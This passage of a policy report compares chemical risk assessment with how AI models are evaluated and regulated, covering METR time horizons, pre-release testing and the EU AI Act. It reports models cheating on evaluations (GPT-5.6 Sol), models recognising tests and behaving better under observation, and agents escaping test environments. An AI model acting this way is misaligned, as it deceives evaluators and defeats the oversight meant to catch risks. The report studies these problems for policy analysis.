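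The gain from precision is small partly because of the measure used. A coin toss gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question half the time, so even perfect accuracy can at most halve the cost per correct decision, while savings of time and money have no such limit. Price and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores wrong decisions. A test that got 20 chemicals right and 50 wrong would score slightly better than one that got 19 right and none wrong.

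Value-of-information analysis deals with this problem by estimating the monetary value of the mistakes a test would help a regulator avoid, then subtracting the cost of obtaining the result. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, also subtracted the cost of delay, meaning the harm that people suffer, or the benefit they forgo, while the regulator waits. They compared a one-year test costing $5,000 with a more exact five-year test costing $5 million, for a hypothetical chemical that reached 350 million people and could kill some of them.

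They also imagined two kinds of regulator. One balances the cost of controls against the lives saved and can always act on its best estimate. The other acts only when it is confident that the risk is above a fixed target. The table gives the value of each test after subtracting the cost of delay.

| Regulator | Uncertainty before testing | Quick test | Slow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balances costs and benefits | Toxicity, very large | $7.0 billion | −$2.3 billion |
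| Balances costs and benefits | Toxicity, smaller | $0.65 billion | $0.70 billion |
| Balances costs and benefits | Toxicity and exposure | $1.6 billion | −$4.6 billion |
| Needs confidence | Toxicity, very large | $28.9 billion | $23.1 billion |
| Needs confidence | Toxicity, smaller | $0.17 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Needs confidence | Toxicity and exposure | $0.02 billion | $6.2 billion |

The slow test has a negative value in two cases because the regulator already knew enough to justify some controls and would have done better to impose them than to wait. In the first case, even perfect information would have a negative value if it took five years to arrive. Provisional controls during the test would avoid much of that loss, but the model doesn't include them.

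The slow test does better in three of the six cases, and by a wide margin in two of them. A regulator that needs confidence often can't use a rough result. With the smaller uncertainty about toxicity, such a regulator could reach a decision on only 9 per cent of chemicals using the quick test, compared with 53 per cent using the slow one. After *East Fork*, EPA is probably more like this regulator than the first. A faster test will help such an agency less unless the courts or Congress also accept less certain evidence.

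Hagiwara and colleagues nevertheless favour the quick test, mainly because it returns more per dollar spent on testing. That is the right measure for an agency limited by its testing budget, since $5 million would pay for 1,000 quick tests. In the last row of the table, those 1,000 results would be worth about $20 billion in total, over three times as much as one slow result. But reviewers would have to turn a thousand files into decisions instead of one, and the record of IRIS and of EPA's new-chemicals programme suggests that their time often runs out before the testing budget does.

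EPA uses this method in the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP). Scientists give rats a chemical for five days and then measure which genes have become more or less active in their organs. They look for the lowest dose at which whole groups of related genes change, and use it to derive a safe daily dose for people. The dose that changes gene activity has usually been within about a factor of ten of the dose that made animals ill in long-term studies. However, the method doesn't identify which illness a chemical might cause, and EPA intended it for chemicals with little or no conventional data.

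In slides for its scientific advisers, EPA (2023) noted that earlier value-of-information studies in toxicology had not explicitly accounted for the timeliness of data. Devito, Harrill and colleagues (2024), in *EPA Value of Information Report*, compared ETAP with conventional testing and assessment and concluded that a timelier product would bring significant public health benefits. EPA was evaluating its own method, and several of these researchers had also worked on the 2022 framework, so an independent repeat would be useful. The researchers did test their assumptions. Hagiwara (2023), in *Case Study Results*, lists separate checks on the size of the exposed population, the cost of controls and the quality of the exposure data, among others.

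### ToxCast and Tox21

Five days is still a long time if there are tens of thousands of chemicals to test. In high-throughput screening, robots put small amounts of many chemicals onto plates of cells or proteins and record the response. Each test, or assay, measures one thing, such as whether a chemical switches on a hormone receptor. EPA started its screening programme, ToxCast, in 2007 with about 300 chemicals. It chose mostly pesticides because companies had already tested them on animals, so it could compare the results. By 2013 it had screened about 1,800 chemicals. Tox21, which EPA runs with the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration, has run a smaller set of assays on about 8,500 substances.

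In an early test in 2012, a team led by Russell Thomas, who later headed EPA's computational toxicology centre and co-wrote both of the recent cost studies described above, used more than 600 ToxCast assays to predict 60 kinds of harm seen in animals. The team tried 84 statistical methods, but the predictions were weak for every kind of harm except a nerve effect typical of certain insecticides. The predictions were also no better than those based on the chemicals' structure alone, which require no laboratory work.

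Screening did better at narrower tasks. EPA combined 18 assays into a model of whether a chemical mimics or blocks oestrogen, and in 2015 it decided to accept the model's results in place of three older screening tests, one of which used live rats. The model worked because scientists understood the oestrogen receptor's biology well and had reliable reference chemicals to check the results against.

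Screening can also set a lower bound on the dose that causes harm. In a 2020 study of 448 chemicals, EPA scientists and their partners in other countries estimated the daily dose that would produce the lowest concentration at which cells responded. For 89 per cent of the chemicals, that dose was lower than the one that harmed animals, typically by a factor of about 100. If people receive far less than the lower bound, the chemical is probably a low priority for assessment. A response in cells is much weaker evidence that a chemical is dangerous, since cells often react at doses that do an animal no apparent harm. The method would have given false reassurance for the remaining 11 per cent, about 50 chemicals, which included many insecticides that act on nerves.

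Regulators have seldom relied on these assays alone. Cells in a dish may not break down a chemical as a liver does, so the assays can miss a substance that becomes toxic only in the body. They also work badly for gases and for substances that don't dissolve. Most importantly, an agency that wants to restrict a chemical has to tell a court what harm it expects, and showing that a chemical activates a receptor doesn't show that it causes illness. The Fifth Circuit objected in *East Fork* when EPA relied on an early sign of harm in human volunteers, and it is unlikely to be more receptive to a change in cultured cells. Automated tests of AI models raise a similar question about how well test results predict what happens in use.

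Animal studies sometimes give different results when scientists repeat them, so no cell test could match them perfectly. Part of ToxCast's apparent failure to predict animal results may therefore come from inconsistency in the animal studies.

### Assessing chemicals as a group

Toxicologists call it regrettable substitution when companies replace a restricted chemical with a less studied relative that also turns out to be harmful. DuPont replaced PFOA with a related compound, GenX, and in 2021 EPA concluded that GenX could harm the liver at very low doses. Plastics manufacturers moved from the phthalate DEHP to DINP and DIDP, and EPA has since found that both pose unreasonable risks.

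If replacements come from the same family, assessing them one at a time can take many years. Suppose that 60 per cent of a family's members are harmful, that companies pick each replacement without knowing which are harmful, and that it takes seven years to assess and restrict each harmful one. On average, companies would use 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 more harmful chemicals before reaching a harmless one, so exposure would continue for 10.5 years after the first restriction. Restricting the whole family would end the exposure at once but would also remove the 40 per cent of members that are harmless.

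The European proposal to restrict PFAS, which five countries submitted in January 2023, is an extreme case of this approach and covers more than 10,000 substances. Its main argument is that nearly all PFAS either persist in the environment for a very long time or break down into others that do. If one turns out to be toxic, nobody can remove it. This affects the calculation because a missed hazard would be permanent, while an unneeded restriction could be lifted later.

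Manufacturers object that the members of the class have little in common apart from their carbon-fluorine bonds. PFOA dissolves in water and stays in the blood for years, but the solid plastics called fluoropolymers have molecules too large to enter cells easily, and hospitals use them in implants and tubing. Refrigerant gases differ from both. Supporters of a class restriction reply that making and disposing of fluoropolymers can release smaller PFAS. The proposal exempts the most valuable uses for five or twelve years, which reduces the harm from a mistaken restriction without requiring anyone to prove each substance harmful.

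A less drastic answer is to divide the family into smaller groups. In 2019 a National Academies committee advising the US Consumer Product Safety Commission concluded that a family of flame retardants containing chlorine or bromine was too varied to assess as a single class, and sorted 161 of its members into 14 subclasses by structure and likely biological effect. EPA sorted more than 6,000 PFAS into about 70 categories in 2021 and planned to order tests on representatives of 24. Grouping saves time only if someone tests the representatives, and EPA had issued only a handful of those orders by October 2024, when it stopped issuing test orders altogether.

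In its work on phthalates, EPA allowed for differences within a group of similar chemicals. It decided that DEHP, DINP and four others disrupt the development of the male reproductive system in the same way, so their effects add up when a person is exposed to several at once. It left out DIDP, which has a very similar structure, because DIDP did not have this effect. EPA also gave each of the six a potency relative to a reference phthalate, since the strongest was about eight times as potent as the weakest. If a worker receives 2 units of a phthalate with a relative potency of 0.5 and 1 unit of the reference phthalate, EPA counts the total as 2 units of the reference. EPA could make these distinctions because scientists had tested all seven on animals. Without such data, it would probably have included DIDP in the group by mistake.

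The same difficulty arises when companies use results for one chemical to show that another is safe, as they did under REACH and the High Production Volume Challenge. Regulators should scrutinize this reasoning equally whether it is used to show that a chemical is safe or harmful.

Courts have also limited agencies' ability to regulate many chemicals at once. Cranor mentions that in 1989 OSHA tried to speed up its work by adopting exposure limits for 428 air contaminants together, mostly from lists compiled by a professional body of industrial hygienists. A federal appeals court overturned the rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that existing levels posed a significant risk and that the new limit was feasible. EPA is in a somewhat stronger position because TSCA expressly allows it to act on a category of chemicals. But a court that wants a separate finding for each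 use of methylene chloride is likely to ask also for evidence about each chemical in a category.

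## How long AI assessments take and how long models stay in use

Chemicals stay on the market for decades, but AI developers replace their leading models within weeks or months. An assessment of one model therefore has to be quick, or its results have to apply to later models.

### How quickly developers replace their models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Their median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

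Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so the real turnover is somewhat slower. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the jumps between leaders have become smaller and more frequent.

Customers can also often keep using a model after another overtakes it, until the developer withdraws it. Epoch's release dates show that Anthropic released six versions of Claude Opus between 22 May 2025 and 28 May 2026, or one every 74 days on average. OpenAI released o1-preview in autumn 2024 and had retired it by January 2026, according to METR (2026), so people could use it for about 16 months at most. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models and studies the risks of letting them act on their own.

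The result of the staleness formula depends heavily on the lifetime L. If L is the median lead of seven weeks, an assessment that takes 60 days is out of date when it appears. If L is the typical 74 days between Opus releases, the assessment is current for 19 per cent of that time, and if L is 16 months, it is current for 88 per cent. The short lifetimes suit questions about the most capable publicly available model, and the 16-month lifetime suits questions about people who still rely on an old model.

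### A laboratory trial with novices

Measuring what people can do with a model takes especially long. Researchers worry that AI could help untrained people learn to make dangerous viruses, because large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, do well on written biology tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models also help with the practical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who attended 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked without a teacher on tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

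The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the group without AI. None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

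The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but far fewer people finished. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. The result is therefore weak evidence of safety even for the models of mid-2025. Cranor's complaint about research habits applies here too, since a significance test mainly limits false alarms.

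The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 237 days after the trial began. The laboratory work took 57 of those days, and analysis, writing and approval took the other 180. Claude Opus 4, one of the main models in the trial, came out on 22 May 2025, and Anthropic released its successor 75 days later. The trial's results were available for none of those 75 days, and would not have been even if the researchers had published on the last day of laboratory work. If people could use Opus 4 for 16 months, the results were available for about 44 per cent of that time. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Participants got some newer models during the trial, but they had GPT-5 for only about two weeks and Opus 4.1 for less than a week.

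Some of what the trial showed probably still applies to later models. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn to handle cells more easily by watching someone do it. Participants who used the models more did not do better. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, but Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer such errors, and they expect people to become better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A later model could help novices much more, and the trial gives little basis for estimating how much.

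### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurement, the 50 per cent time horizon, is much quicker. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that METR predicts a model will complete half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a new model. Staff set up access, try the model on a few practice tasks and choose the software it will act through. They then run it six times on each task in the main set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. The runs should take about a day, but the software breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

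The published results often came later than that. The table combines the dates in METR's log with Epoch's release dates and applies the staleness formula to five models.

| Model | Released | Days until METR's result | Days until the successor | Share of that period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 77 | 93 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 25 | 73 | 66% |
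| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 55 | 84 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 15 | 70 | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 36 | 49 | 27% |

The calculation assumes that a model's useful life ends when its developer releases the next general model in the series, which makes the shares look worse than they are for customers who don't switch. It also assumes that METR started work on the day of release. With early access METR can start sooner, and it published its figure for GPT-5 within a day of release.

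METR's main difficulty in 2026 was running out of hard enough tasks, rather than speed. Its original tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR expanded its task suite in January, raising the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

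METR's curve shows why it needs such long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes. The curve is symmetrical if task length is on a logarithmic scale, so the length at which the model would succeed only 20 per cent of the time is

12 hours × (12 hours ÷ 70 minutes) ≈ 123 hours

METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours when Lee (2026) wrote about it in April. To set a good upper limit, METR would need tasks that the model fails four times out of five, which would take a person about three working weeks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

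Longer tasks are slow to prepare because METR also has to find out how long people need for them. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Three attempts at each of 30 tasks of 123 hours would take 30 contractors about nine weeks, which is longer than the median lead on Epoch's index. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used elsewhere, the work would cost about $1.7 million, and more if some attempts failed. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in its January suite and relied on estimates for the rest.

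METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without time horizons. By 6 October 2026, METR had logged no new model since May. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the model cheated so often that METR (2026) got three incompatible results.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
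| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first figure would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

Critics dispute how useful the time horizons ever were. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR acknowledges much of the criticism about realism. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that METR ran out of tasks only at the 50 per cent level, and that plenty remain for measuring 80 or 95 per cent success. His argument holds for an employer who wants reliable work, but it matters less for assessing danger, because a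 person who wants to do harm can try again. Three independent attempts at a task with a 50 per cent success rate give an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one success.

### Testing before release

Testing a model before release covers the whole time it is in use, but the developer loses sales in the meantime and has little reason to wait long. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given staff and other testers only days for testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts this with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." OpenAI released o3, the model being tested, five days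 after the Financial Times story appeared.

The witnesses were anonymous. Fewer days don't necessarily mean less testing, since computers can run many of the tests at once, but people who probe a model by hand can't speed up in the same way. The report also mentioned fewer resources.

Developers are unlikely to return to six months of testing without a common rule. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year after its long test period. But at the pace of 2024 to 2026, the lead would change three or four times during six months of testing, so a developer that waited alone would often release a model that rivals had already overtaken.

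Government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also need developers to give them unreleased models early enough. But more days would not always help. METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol left the model's time horizon unsettled because the method failed, so METR had to judge the model partly from other scores that OpenAI supplied and from the long-term trend. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), was published 13 days after METR's evaluation. It covers Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI treats all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Treating a model as dangerous without an exact measurement resembles EPA's orders on new chemicals that have too little data. It is a sensible response to a short test period, as long as the safeguards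 work.

Private evaluators also check what developers write about their own models, which creates a second queue. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of a risk report that Anthropic had produced in February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought a staff survey had too small a sample to provide much evidence about risk. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 between the report and the review. Similarly, under REACH, companies filed their dossiers by the deadline and ECHA spent years finding the gaps.

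### Models that disappear and models that stay

When a developer withdraws a model that runs only on its own servers, outsiders can no longer test it, so it leaves the queue even if nobody has assessed it. Assessors therefore have to finish before the withdrawal. In January 2026 METR recalculated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Toxicologists, by contrast, can still test a chemical that went on sale in 1976.

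Open-weight models are more like the chemicals on the TSCA Inventory. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and change them, and nobody can recall every copy. Epoch's table includes at least seven such models from the first half of 2026, made by Google and the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. METR's log contains several open-weight models but none after November 2025. METR says it also needs to find a reliable service that will run them without keeping data from its private tasks.

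A slow assessment of an open-weight model can still be useful because these models stay in use for so long. The novice trial took 272 days, counting from the release of Opus 4. If people use a model for ten years, the results of an assessment that takes that long are available for 93 per cent of the time. Slow assessments of hosted models can also be useful for judging open-weight models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out three weeks before the novice trial was published, and it scored higher on Epoch's index than Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which were among the strongest models when the trial started. The trial's findings therefore appeared at about the time they became relevant to people with access to open-weight models. However, Epoch's index measures general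 ability, and a model with the same score may be better or worse at biology.

Modified versions add to the number of models to assess. Suppose people publish 100 altered versions of each of the seven open-weight models. A team that needed a week for each version would take more than 13 years to assess all 700 one at a time. Most changes are probably trivial, so assessors would do better to test the original model and a few versions that alter its abilities or remove its safeguards, much as EPA planned to test representatives of groups of PFAS. Assessors also have to account for the tools people connect to a model, which can give it abilities that the weights alone don't provide.

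Epoch's index covered 168 models released since January 2023, or about four a month. METR added about 20 models to its log in the 14 months to May 2026, or about 1.5 a month. At these rough rates, the number of models METR hadn't tested grew by about 2.5 a month, before subtracting any that developers withdrew. Not every model in the index warrants a METR test, and METR says it doesn't aim to be comprehensive.

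### Carrying results over to a successor

Assessors could avoid most of this work if results for one model also held for the next. Measurements of general ability provide some support for this. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.6 on Epoch's index and Opus 4.7 scored 156.3, and their ranges largely overlap. Epoch also gives the pre-release and released versions of GPT-5.5 a single score, which assumes they are equally capable.

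METR's time-horizon estimate rose from about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, 73 days later, although the ranges overlap. Estimates for the same model can also change when the tests do. When METR moved to its new suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. A regulator comparing last year's figure with this year's would need to know which suite METR used for each.

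If a test shows that a model can help with something dangerous, a more capable successor probably can too, unless its developer has added safeguards. A model's failure on such a test is much weaker evidence that its successor will fail too. Assessors with little time could therefore accept old evidence of danger and repeat only the tests that models have so far failed.

A model's behaviour is harder to predict from earlier versions than its ability is. METR's usual scoring method had worked well enough for earlier models but broke down on GPT-5.6 Sol because Sol cheated so much, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier models' scores.

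METR has responded partly by assessing companies as a whole. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan for regular assessments based on tests of a company's most advanced models, evidence from real use and information from the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR's *Featured Research* dates the report 19 May, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. The assessed models were out of date, but a company's monitoring and security probably change more slowly, so findings about them should last longer.

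One weakness of assessing a company is that the company controls most of the evidence. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers.

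The estimates had also risen quickly. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Its report on Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, and the figure reached 1.9 once METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who could test only public models would have got 1.7.

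### What automation has gained and missed

Automated tests have made assessment faster. METR replaced its own testing software with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed and many evaluators use. METR has also released Hawk, a platform for running large numbers of tests in the cloud, and its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that at least one government unit uses Hawk. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), announced MirrorCode, a test that Epoch built with METR. In this test, models work for weeks without help to rebuild real programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56 per cent by July 2026, so the test could still measure improvement.

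Quick benchmark scores can also be used to estimate results that take longer to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam, an investor and writer, mentions a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. GPT-5.5, which METR had not measured, scored about three points more than Claude Opus 4.6. By this rule, its horizon would be about 1.5 times as long as Opus 4.6's, or just under two hours. Like California's quick cancer potencies, this is a rough estimate where there would otherwise be none.

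Naam mainly argues that such figures are a poor guide to real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own staff use AI, and he calculates from it that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustments. Part of the gap arises because METR's contractors know less about a task than a company's staff do and so take longer, but the remaining gap is large. METR itself found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a computer checks it against a fixed test.

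The novice trial showed the same gap in biology, where strong scores on written tests did not lead to clear gains in lab work. Similarly, ToxCast's cell tests did not reliably predict illness in animals.

Automated tests also quickly become too easy for new models. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, outside researchers tried to estimate how long a problem it could solve without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra was near the limit of what their tasks could measure, so they could place its 50 per cent horizon only between eight minutes and an hour. They had earlier predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

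Computing costs are rising as AI tests get longer, but they are not yet high compared with the cost of toxicology studies. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR recently let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on making a small AI model train faster. A hundred such runs would cost at most $1 million, less than the $2 million to $3 million for a long-term cancer study in rats. The novice trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, so their pay alone would have cost about $565,000 at an assumed $25 an hour.

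Skilled people are probably the tighter limit, as they were at EPA. METR had about 30 staff when The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it. Most of its money comes from private philanthropy, and the companies whose models it tests give it free computing credits. It still needs people to design tasks, check suspicious runs and decide what a result means. In its study of training speed, careful checking showed that the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise.

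Some models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. An automated summary on PulseAugur reports that METR raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, because it could weaken tests of whether the model behaves as intended. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of ordinary sessions, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see about two cases of misbehaviour in 1,000 tests, compared with 20 in 1,000 ordinary sessions. Running ten times as many tests would make their estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. They would have to make the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, which takes skilled work and slows the assessment further.

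## What laws and company policies require before an AI model is released

As of late 2026, neither the European Union nor the three US states with laws on advanced AI require developers to get official permission before releasing a model. Developers assess their own models, and officials or outside experts check some of that work, mostly after release. The rules therefore resemble REACH more than EPA's review of new chemicals, though they differ in how much evidence a developer must produce.

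| Regime | Condition for release | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | Models already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developer judges the risk acceptable | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | EU AI Office, mainly after release | Models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply |
| California's SB 53 | Developer publishes a report | Developer | State officials | No report unless the developer substantially modifies them |
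| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Developer | State officials | Company-wide duties apply |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California | Developer | Independent auditor every year from 2028 | Company-wide duties apply |
| White House accord | None that a court could enforce | Company | Auditor and board committee | No binding rule |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable of large-scale harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and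 reduce the risks.

Most of these developers have signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies its risks, which always include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If it isn't, the signatory has to add safeguards and repeat the process before releasing the model.

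The company also writes the criteria for acceptable risk, so it does both the risk assessment and the risk management that the Red Book tried to distinguish. To limit this conflict of interest, the Code suggests that the executive who oversees risk assessment should not also run research or products. It also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless the developer searches early and can't find qualified ones. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, much longer than the few days OpenAI's testers reportedly had in 2025.

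The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives the developer's report by the day of release. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version and supply the full report up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore not see the full evidence until people have been using the model for three weeks.

A developer must update the report when something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. If it plans such a change, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, but many leading models now have a successor before then.

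### The lighter route for similar models

The Code requires less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and know of no other change that would materially raise the risk. It then does not need outside evaluators, six-monthly updates or a public summary.

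This resembles read-across for chemicals and is a sensible way to save effort when assessing a smaller or cheaper version of a model that has already been assessed. A flagship successor will usually score too high to qualify, although the Code lets developers disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Successive Claude Opus models can score almost the same on Epoch's index, but the Code's criteria concern the abilities relevant to each risk, which may rise faster than a general score. Quick benchmarks may also miss changes in behaviour, such as the cheating that spoiled METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol.

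The rule for choosing a reference model is harder to defend. The model must have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, so a developer can use an older model that nobody assessed under these rules as its standard of safety. The developer must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but it may have no such grounds because nobody looked for them. EPA worried that people would similarly assume grandfathered chemicals were safe.

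### Older models in the EU

Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gets the extra time, but its successor came out three days after the cutoff. The extra time matters more for open-weight models, which people can keep using, than for models that developers run on their own servers, many of which will have been withdrawn by 2027.

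This is much milder than grandfathering under TSCA, which had no end date. The Act's treatment of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, is closer to TSCA's. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, which gave companies more time to release systems that will be exempt.

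The cutoff is harder to apply to modified models. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, explains that an original model and its modified version both get the extra time if both came out before August 2025, and that neither does if both came out later. These two cases don't cover an open-weight model released before August 2025 that another company modifies today.

### Enforcement since August 2026

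The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it and require safeguards. In serious cases it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release.

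The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office was still analysing the answers. She had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. OpenAI and Anthropic then received further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. The companies had reported such incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press and did not know how many there had been.

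Reviewing these answers will require staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the policy group Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. REACH showed that an agency that has to check everything can fall behind even when companies file on time. The AI Office has far fewer files than ECHA, but each one may describe a model that its developer is about to replace.

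### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra requirements, including publishing a framework that explains how they will test for catastrophic risks and protect against them.

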